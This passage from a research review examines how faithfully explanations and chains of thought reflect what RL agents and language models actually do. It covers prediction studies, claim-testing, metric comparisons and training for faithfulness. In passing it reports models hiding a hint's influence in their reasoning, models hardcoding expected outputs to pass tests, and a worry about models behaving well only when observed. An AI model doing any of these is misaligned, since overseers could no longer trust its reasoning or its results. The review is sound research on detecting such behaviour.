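Zhang and colleagues also recruited 29 people, who watched part of an agent's route and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and did not differ significantly from the odds with explanations by a human expert. They were about 14 times as high as with explanations based on a sample of the agent's behaviour. These ratios suggest that the sample-based explanations were worse than no explanation, yet people did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the sample-based ones.

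Some of the explanations contained hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations generally did not correlate with how well people predicted the agent's actions or how helpful they found the explanations. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation in GPT-4's predictions either. Among the exceptions was the comparison between tree-based and human explanations, where people predicted less accurately when they believed they had spotted a hallucination.

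The participants had to mark anything they thought was false or illogical, and their marks did not significantly match the real hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, but the study is too small to establish this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, where 1 would mean no ability to detect hallucinations, and its standard error is consistent with values from about 0.26 to 10.

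False statements did little harm to prediction. This is less surprising, since someone who learns that the agent is exploring can often work out its next move, even if the explanation also mentions rubble that isn't there. In interviews, some participants accepted explanations that they knew were plausible but not faithful. They admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much as the alternative or more, reasoning that it could be valid for some other policy.

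An explanation without hallucinations can still be unfaithful, because it can describe every room and piece of rubble correctly but give the wrong reason for the agent's move.

### Faithful to the tree but not to the policy

In the tree method, the language model explains a tree that imitates the policy. Suppose that a tree chooses the same action as a delivery robot in 920 of 1,000 states, and that the language model describes the tree's path correctly in 950. Suppose also that in 300 of the 920 matching states, the robot turned back because its battery was low, while the tree used distance from the base. These criteria usually lead to the same action because the battery runs down as the robot travels. Then 95% of the explanations describe the tree correctly, and the tree matches the robot's action in 92% of states, but at most 620 explanations, or 62%, can give the robot's actual reason.

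*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) draws a similar distinction for narratives written from a structured report of what an agent did. A narrative can match the report without matching the original record, so the researchers also have people compare narratives with the record. This catches errors in the report but not wrong explanations of why the agent acted as it did, since the record contains only the agent's behaviour.

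Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the actual decision process, but argue that an explanation needs only enough faithfulness to be useful, just as people predict their pets' behaviour with imperfect ideas of how pets think. Such an explanation may be enough to predict what the robot will do, but an engineer who wants to stop it turning back too early would need to know whether to change the battery or the map.

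The tree path also contains only tests of the current state, so it doesn't include the later reward that an action might bring. *TalkToAgent* (2025) classifies the method as a feature-importance explanation, and connects a language model to several explanation tools, including some that compare the agent's behaviour with alternatives.

### Testing each claim on the trained policy

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) checks verbal explanations against the policy itself. In its system, FAX, a language model drafts an explanation using standard tools, such as SHAP scores for each feature's importance. It then splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests of each doubtful one. Each test edits the state and runs the trained policy on the result. For example, to test the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the system can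 remove the iron from the state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the test counts against the claim, and the system removes or rewrites it.

Kim and colleagues trained three agents for their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They rewarded the first agent for progress towards diamonds and the second for collecting many items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?"

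To score an explanation, the researchers have a language model derive five predictions from it. Each prediction pairs an edited state with the action that the explanation implies the agent would take there. The researchers then run the agent on each edited state, and the score is the share of predictions that match what it does.

| How the system produced the explanation | Faithfulness score | Informativeness | Fluency |
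|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model with tools, no checks | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Claims tested on the policy (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Access to the tools made almost no difference unless the system used them to test its claims. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft (the reflection version) did not help either. When Kim and colleagues compared FAX with the reflection version on identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios, so the extra rewriting can't account for the improvement. A language model rated explanations about as informative and fluent when they predicted the agent's behavior badly as when they predicted it well.

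However, FAX checks its claims with the same kind of state edit that the benchmark uses to score them. If an explanation reports what the agent did after an edit, the evaluator can copy that report as its prediction, which is bound to be right if the benchmark tests the same edit. This is a form of answer leakage. Kim and colleagues gave copied predictions less weight in a separate evaluation on tabular data, but they describe no such correction for Crafter. They also say that they did not compare FAX with a version that makes as many extra queries to the policy without aiming them at particular claims. Some of the gain may therefore come from reporting more facts about the agent's behaviour, though those facts would still be true of the agent being explained.

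The tests also suit some questions better than others. Removing iron can show whether iron affects the agent's next action, as the pay rise did in the loan example. But the questions in ten of the scenarios are about the agent's plans, and these agents are deep Q-networks, which compute a value for each available action and do not output a plan. FAX scored 0.48 on these questions, but every prediction was about a single action in an edited state, so the score does not show whether the agent would carry out the sequence of steps in the explanation, or whether it represented that sequence when it acted.

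The results on tabular data show that an explanation method's score can depend on which policy it explains. Kim and colleagues used classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit, and scored explanations on whether they predicted if an edit to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output. Random guessing would score 0.5. A language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX at 0.70, presumably because it could often guess how a sensible classifier would respond to a change in glucose. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each classifier and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text. Its earlier score had depended partly on the classifiers behaving as common sense would suggest.

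### Summaries of an agent's whole strategy

An agent's strategy may be visible only over many actions. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) converted an agent's observations and actions into captions such as "move forward" and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise many episodes. They tested the summaries on eight agents in simple grid games and in Crafter. For comparison, graduate students with reinforcement learning experience watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries.

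The generated summaries covered 84% of the students' points on average, and the students' judgements supported 84% of the generated points, with partial matches counting as half. These are good results for describing the agent's behaviour, but weak evidence about its reasons, because the students had also only watched it.

One of the Crafter agents chose every action at random, so its actual decision process is known. The points published from its summary attribute its failures to a poor survival strategy, a lack of understanding of what crafting requires, and a failure to learn from past mistakes. They also call its behaviour predictable, and none of them mentions that it acted at random. Yet this summary had the highest precision of all eight, at 93%. It describes the results of acting at random quite well but attributes them to a strategy the agent did not have.

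In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the summaries to a video of the agent's most important moments. People who read a summary were not significantly better at picking out the agent from three short videos than people who had watched the highlights, but they were significantly more confident for one of the three agents. Hong and Roth likewise found that explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

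### What critical states reveal

Another kind of explanation identifies the moments that mattered most. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds these critical states with a mask network, which at each step either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. The network receives the same reward as the agent, plus a small bonus for every action it replaces. It therefore learns to replace actions wherever a random one does little harm, and the states where it lets the agent act are the critical ones.

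To test the result, the researchers let the agent play until it reaches the stretch of the game with the highest importance, force it to act at random there, and then let it continue as usual. If d is the average change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the whole game, then

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L).

The second term of the fidelity score, the log of the fraction of steps randomized, corrects for length, since a longer stretch of random actions normally changes the reward more. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and random actions during ten of them change the reward by half the possible maximum. The fidelity score is log(0.5) − log(0.1) = 1.61. If they changed the reward by only a tenth of the maximum, the score would be zero.

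Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such tests as the usual way to measure how closely an explanation reflects the agent's true policy or behaviour. The tests establish that an action has a causal effect on the reward, but the reason for a decision lies in what led to the action. Suppose a self-driving car brakes before a crossing where a child is standing. Random actions there would be disastrous, so the state is critical. It would be just as critical if the car had braked because of the painted lines and had not detected the child. A high fidelity score shows that the explanation has identified the right moment, but not what the car was responding to.

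### Retraining from the explained states

If critical states are where the agent's choices matter most, they may also be good states to start training from. Cheng and colleagues started some training episodes from critical states and others from the task's normal beginning, and gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They compared this with the same procedure using randomly chosen states the agent had visited in place of the critical ones. The table shows the average reward, except for malware, where it shows the percentage of attempts that evaded a detector.

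| Task | Before retraining | Retrained from random states | Retrained from critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
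| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware mutation | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

In the four robot simulations, random states produced 86% to 94% of the improvement, so the agents gained mostly from the extra training and exploration, and little from the explanation. In the other four tasks, the critical states that the explanation identified were more useful for training than random ones. Random states produced about a fifth of the improvement in driving and made the agent worse in network defence. The difference is less certain for malware, because the standard deviations were about 8 points.

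How much the agent improves also depends on how researchers use the explanation. When Cheng and colleagues retrained the driving agent starting only from its critical states, as an earlier method had done, its reward fell from 10.30 to 7.62. Its reward rose to 17.03 when they mixed in normal starting points and rewarded exploration. The same method identified the critical states in both cases, so the change in reward can't measure how faithful the explanation was.

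A correct explanation may also bring no improvement. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already have learnt the best action for a critical state. Suppose it always makes the right choice there and earns a reward of 10, but would earn nothing if it acted at random. The state is highly critical, but further training can't raise the agent's reward there. In another state, the agent might earn 4 when a different action would earn 6. It would lose less by acting at random there, but retraining could raise its reward by half.

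Retraining therefore helps to show where an agent can do better, but not why the original agent acted as it did, partly because it produces a new policy. Suppose a driving agent pulls out in front of another car, and retraining from that moment teaches it to wait. The original agent may have failed to detect the car, or it may have detected it and learnt that other drivers usually brake. Retraining could correct either fault. To find out which fault the agent had, researchers would have to remove the other car or change its speed, and see whether the original agent's decision changes.

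## Whether the tests agree and whether training on them helps

Anyone who wants to train a policy to explain itself faithfully first has to choose a test of faithfulness. The choice matters because the few direct comparisons show that different tests often give different results for the same explanations.

### Conflicting labels for the same text

The two measures that Dhaini and colleagues used conflicted on about half of the explanations, even though one of the three tests in the first measure is almost the same as the second measure. The second measure relies on editing the explanation.

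Some of the disagreement may come from the cutoff the researchers chose for the first measure, which scores explanations from 0 to 1. They labelled only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If the second measure labelled 75% as faithful, at least half of the labels would conflict, even if every explanation in the top quarter also passed the second test. Two unrelated measures could also conflict this often. If the second labelled half of the explanations as faithful at random, the expected conflict would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5. The result therefore shows that the labels are not interchangeable, but not how differently the two measures would rank the explanations.

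Even a single test can give different results depending on who or what reads the text. In a hint test, someone has to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the reasoning texts for the 10,276 answers that hints had changed in *Lie to Me*. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search and sent the remaining texts to a panel of three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The measured rates of faithfulness were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (The published word-search rates for each kind of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, so the first figure is less certain than the others.)

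The gap was widest for hints about a professor's opinion, which the panel method counted as acknowledged in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. The panel method alone found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and Sonnet alone in two. The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of all cases with this hint, but given their rates, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06. For hints about an automatic grader, the panel method's rate was 80.6%, Sonnet's was 77.7%, and kappa was 0.42.

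Each classifier may be right by its own standard, since a model that writes "the professor suggested B, but I should check" has mentioned the opinion without giving it as a reason. The choice of standard also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Two published rates may therefore differ only because they came from different classifiers.

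### Measuring the route from question to answer

Hints and edits have to be designed separately for each task. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked for measures that apply to any written reasoning. They argue that information from the prompt P should reach the answer A through the chain of thought C, and not by a shortcut that bypasses it. This gives three requirements:

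- Sufficiency: the reasoning is enough to predict the answer. The remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), should be low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A model that answers first in effect and then writes a justification can meet the first requirement without meeting the third.

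One way to measure necessity is to stop the model from using its reasoning when it answers, and compare the resulting probabilities with the usual ones:

KL-Nec = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)).

Suppose a model normally gives one of two options a probability of 0.90. If hiding the reasoning lowers that probability to 0.50, KL-Nec is about 0.37. If the probability falls only to 0.85, KL-Nec is about 0.01, so the reasoning made little difference. A matching measure of completeness hides the prompt instead. Jia and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word, and how this sensitivity is divided between the prompt and the reasoning.

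The measures were checked on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures also favoured Qwen, but KL-Nec favoured DeepSeek by a statistically significant margin.

Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own. That may be right, but the hint stays in the prompt when the reasoning is hidden, so a model that openly follows a hint might give the same answer from the prompt alone and have a low KL-Nec. The reversal may mean that admitting to using a hint and needing the written reasoning are different properties. The successes are also weak evidence, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time.

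### Testing the tests on models with known reasons

A better check requires explanations already known to be true or false of a model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates them by giving copies of a model different beliefs. For example, one copy learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and another learns that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that cites Berlin is therefore faithful to the first copy but not the second. For the first copy, a metric should score the Berlin explanation above the London one. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs it ranks correctly, which would be about half if it scored at random.

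The table shows results for five metrics that apply to chains of thought. Four use the edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with those that influence the reasoning.

| Metric | Fact-checking: Qwen | Fact-checking: Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen | Counting objects: Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen | Multi-step questions: Gemma |
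|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

No metric was clearly better than chance for both models on every task. Paraphrasing came closest. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task, including two on a fourth task about analogies, but the difference from 0.50 was significant in only five.

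The results depend on whether the models adopted the new beliefs. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. The models nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so the analogy results are weak evidence about the metrics. On fact-checking, the fairest test, the filler metric scored 0.824 for one model and 0.280 for the other. The filler metric isn't a dependable measure of faithfulness, because it favored true explanations for one model and false explanations for the other.

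The high scores also depended on how the researchers changed the beliefs. In the main experiments, they put the new fact in the prompt. When they edited Qwen's weights instead, all five metrics scored below 0.50 on fact-checking, perhaps because those edits were less successful.

Two further metrics, simulatability and a version of Atanasova and colleagues' word insertions, scored close to zero. Both usually gave the two explanations the same score, rather than scoring the false one higher, and a tie counted as a failure. The filler metric's score also dropped, from 0.824 to 0.008, when Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the filler changed Qwen's answer instead of how far the answer's probability fell. Their version of simulatability measured how well the model's original output could be predicted, so its low score isn't evidence against tests that use changed inputs, such as Mayne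 and colleagues'.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

If no test is dependable by itself, training a model to do well on one could improve the score without improving the explanations. But Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for correct answers lowered faithfulness in two families of models, so several groups have tried to train for faithfulness directly.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps another model, the simulator, predict how the first model answers a changed question. In their main setting, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question omits it. The simulator sees the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning counts as faithful if the simulator correctly predicts the answer to the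 question without the cue. The model may keep deferring to the user, as long as its reasoning makes this clear. It also loses reward if it claims an influence that the cue did not have.

When the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it, with instructions to state the cue's influence explicitly. It has up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful text more probable and the unfaithful text less probable:

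loss = −R · log p(faithful text) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful text)).

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

For most datasets, Hase and Potts used 1,000 two-option questions for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained on six kinds of cue and tested on six others. Their summary score was the square root of recall × specificity, where recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, recall for gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the score would rise from about 0.34 to 0.92. Over four datasets, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. The low false alarm rate matters because a model that had only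 learnt to report a cue's influence every time would have a high one.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and called the act minor. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, and wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answered "no", but a reader could now tell that it would have answered "yes" if she hadn't given her opinion.

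The improvement carried over to new cues and new subjects. On held-out cues, gpt-oss-120b scored 81%, compared with about 67% after reinforcement learning without rewriting. But Qwen3-235B-A22B's score rose only from 53% to 57% on cues that argued against an option, while in the same experiment it rose from 34% to 72% on cues that argued for one. If the model had learnt to report whatever changed its answer, the direction of the cue should not have mattered so much.

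Hase and Potts also trained models on questions that a language model had changed, for example by asking about a different mineral. To make the simulator rely on the reasoning, they kept only questions on which the simulator and the model it was simulating disagreed about the correct answer. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points, and it didn't improve at all on general knowledge questions. Training on cues didn't help with these changed questions, or vice versa.

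### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a simpler reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the model's decision changes. The model then explains its decision on the edited question. The reward is 1 if the decision changed and the explanation mentions the insertion, or if the decision did not change and the explanation leaves the insertion out. Otherwise the reward is 0.

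In their example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model first answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding "secretly" makes the model answer that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation should mention that word.

The researchers built separate data for each model, because an insertion that changes one model's decision may not change another's. The insertion changed the decision in half of the cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get only half the reward. Their final measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether the insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a model's explanations mention the insertion in 40 of the 50 cases where it changed the decision and in 10 of the 50 where it didn't. The average reward is 0.80, and the correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500 =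 0.60.

Training used questions about sentence meaning and social situations. With random words, the correlation reached 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. With phrases such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", it rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. It was as high as 0.691 on datasets the models had not trained on.

Transfer to a new kind of insertion was weak. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on user opinions, but training on opinions did not help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues regard the 0.178 as a hint that the model had learnt a general rule connecting influence to disclosure, but one small effect in one model is weak evidence for that.

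They also trained models simply to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models became fairly accurate, yet still left the insertion out of their explanations or wrote that it had no effect. Knowing what influenced a decision and putting it in an explanation therefore seem to require separate training. (The paper reports identical correlations for the two kinds of training on user opinions, so one pair of figures may be a mistake.)

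The reward uses word matching to detect mentions, so an explanation saying that the inserted word "secretly" made no difference would earn the reward in a case where the word had changed the decision. Young's classifiers differed over the same distinction between mentioning something and giving it as a reason. The trained models didn't get their scores by copying more of the question, but they wrote shorter explanations, especially when they left out the inserted word.

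### Training on one test and measuring the others

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use a method called FaithMATE to see how training a model on one faithfulness metric affects its scores on the others. They have the model write several chains of thought for a question and score them with one metric. They then train the model either on the highest-scoring chain alone or to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one, and measure the trained model with all the metrics.

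A contextual metric uses the text of the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues' edits do, while a parametric metric changes the model's weights. The parametric metric in these experiments comes from Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method, and measures the share of reasoning steps that change the answer when they are removed from the weights. The experiments covered three models with four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

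Training on either kind of test usually improved scores on the other. Contextual training improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and parametric training improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). These counts don't show much asymmetry, but Sun and colleagues describe the relationship as asymmetric. They say parametric training gives more consistent gains and recommend it as the more general target. They also left one configuration out of the second count, but apparently not out of the first.

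The differences among the contextual metrics are better evidence. On science questions, training on the parametric metric raised it by about 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the filler metric achieved 83% of that gain, while training on the added-mistakes metric achieved about a fifth. Parametric training also improved the filler and early-answer scores in all 11 cases. Most of these gains are small, so even a consistent improvement can leave the explanations largely unchanged.

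Training on one contextual metric improved another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. The clearest conflict was between the metrics for added mistakes and paraphrasing. A model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer when researchers add a mistake to the reasoning, but not when they reword it. Training on the added-mistakes metric made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases.

A model that had simply become easier to disturb would also show this pattern, but another experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues combined the parameter changes from two trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on early answers and one on filler. Replacing the combined model's reasoning with filler lowered the probability of its answer by 0.380 on average, compared with 0.155 for the original model. Paraphrasing the reasoning changed the probability by 0.040,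 compared with 0.022 for the original. Unless larger shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, the combined model depended much more than the original on the meaning of its reasoning and was only slightly more sensitive to the wording.

Sun and colleagues don't claim to validate any metric. If all the metrics shared a flaw, training could improve every one of them without making the reasoning more faithful.

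### The case for training on consistency

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness as part of a larger programme to make models self-consistent. They argue that some failures persist because standard training specifies and judges a model's behaviour one input at a time, and each response can look reasonable by itself. Sycophancy, for example, becomes visible only when someone compares the answers a model gives to users who ask the same question but hold different opinions.

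They propose to train on relations between outputs. A consistency function φ scores two or more inputs together with the model's outputs, and training maximises its average, usually alongside an ordinary objective L:

L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and λ sets how much consistency counts. For a chain of thought, the second input is a version of the first, altered based on a factor that is decisive according to the reasoning. The function is 0 if the reasoning explains the difference in the model's behaviour and −1 otherwise. Hase and Potts' method fits this scheme.

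Pres and colleagues think such relations are often easier to specify than correct behaviour, because a judge can recognise that two responses conflict without knowing which is right. They also hope that training on many relations will teach models to respect relations they weren't trained on, much as training on some instructions teaches them to follow new ones. The failed transfers in the experiments above suggest that training on one or two kinds of change is unlikely to achieve this, but no one in these studies trained models on a wide variety.

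They raise several objections themselves. A model can avoid contradictions by giving cautious, empty answers, so they would combine consistency with rewards for helpfulness. Consistency could also make a model rigid where it should respond to context. They cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse, and accept that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty". Strong pressure for consistency might also encourage a model to form a picture of itself that it could use to behave well only when observed. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately may be easier to oversee, because it might report a deceptive intention and because deception becomes harder to maintain as the number of checks grows.

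Training can also make the explanation and the policy consistent by changing either one. In the loan example, it could change the explanation to cite postcode, or change the policy to use income. Pres and colleagues call the first self-description and the second self-alignment. Both would give a perfect score, but an applicant could learn why the bank had refused her last year only from the first.

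### What the training changed

A better score may therefore mean that the explanation improved, that the policy changed to fit it, or that the model learnt something about the test. Different measurements can tell these possibilities apart.

| Measurement before and after training | What it can reveal | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on the same inputs | Whether the policy changed | Partly Hase and Potts, Sun and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, through accuracy or an answer-only simulator |
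| How often a cue changes the decision | Whether the policy relies on the cue more or less | Hase and Potts; Jia and colleagues |
| The effect of editing the reasoning | Whether the text has more influence on the answer | Sun and colleagues; Jia and colleagues |
| A test unlike the one used in training | Whether only the trained score improved | All of these and Cheah and colleagues, with mixed results |

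Hase and Potts used a second simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning. On questions with cues, its performance hardly changed during training, while the simulator that read the reasoning improved greatly, so the gain came from the reasoning. This was partly by design, since they included many of the model's original answers in the training data to keep its decisions stable. On the changes written by a language model, the answer-only simulator improved on two of the four datasets. The answers in those two had become more predictable, so the explanations contributed little to the gain. Hase and Potts did not edit the new confessions to see whether the answers depended on them, so a confession may be accurate without having caused the answer.

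Cheah and colleagues can't make the same separation between better disclosure and changed decisions. Before training, they labelled which insertions influenced the model's decisions, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. As they point out, the trained model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the correlation even if disclosure did not improve. They did not measure any drift, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the original decisions or the trained model's.

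Training changed the policy in FaithMATE. Accuracy on the science questions rose by an average of 6.3 or 7.8 points, depending on the kind of training, but accuracy on the logic questions rose by less than 0.1 points. The improvement helps users, but the new explanations mostly come from a better policy, so they can't be used to explain the old policy's mistakes.

Jia and colleagues try to change the policy by altering how the model learns from the reward for correct answers, while leaving the reward itself unchanged. In their most successful method, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to the change in parameters, which should discourage a shortcut from prompt to answer. They tested it on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught a small Gemma model to follow the guess, usually without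 mentioning it. With CoT Gradient, the model mentioned the guess much more often and was more accurate when the guess was wrong, so its decisions had changed as well as its explanations.

To test whether the mentions mattered, they altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. If the effect through the reasoning is 0.3 and the effect through the prompt is 0.1, their index is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5. Negative values mean the prompt has more influence. The index became increasingly negative under ordinary training and stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient. This is more direct evidence than a count of mentions, because changing a sentence that was only added for show would not change the answer.

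The effect on behaviour varied with the task. In a programming task, models could pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of repairing the code. They learnt to do this under every method, but with CoT Gradient they stated the plan in their reasoning far more often. In a third experiment, a Qwen model was trained on mathematics without hints and later given wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model did, but it kept mentioning them, while the normally trained model mentioned them less and less as training went on.

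None of these four studies trained a model whose reasons the researchers already knew. Researchers could do this with Zaman and Srivastava's altered models. For example, they could take the copy altered to treat Berlin as the capital of France, train it on one of these tests, and check whether its explanations cite Berlin more often while it still treats Berlin as the capital. A high score alone would not show that the explanations give the model's actual reasons, since Zhu and colleagues' model earned nearly the maximum reward while giving mostly false reasons.
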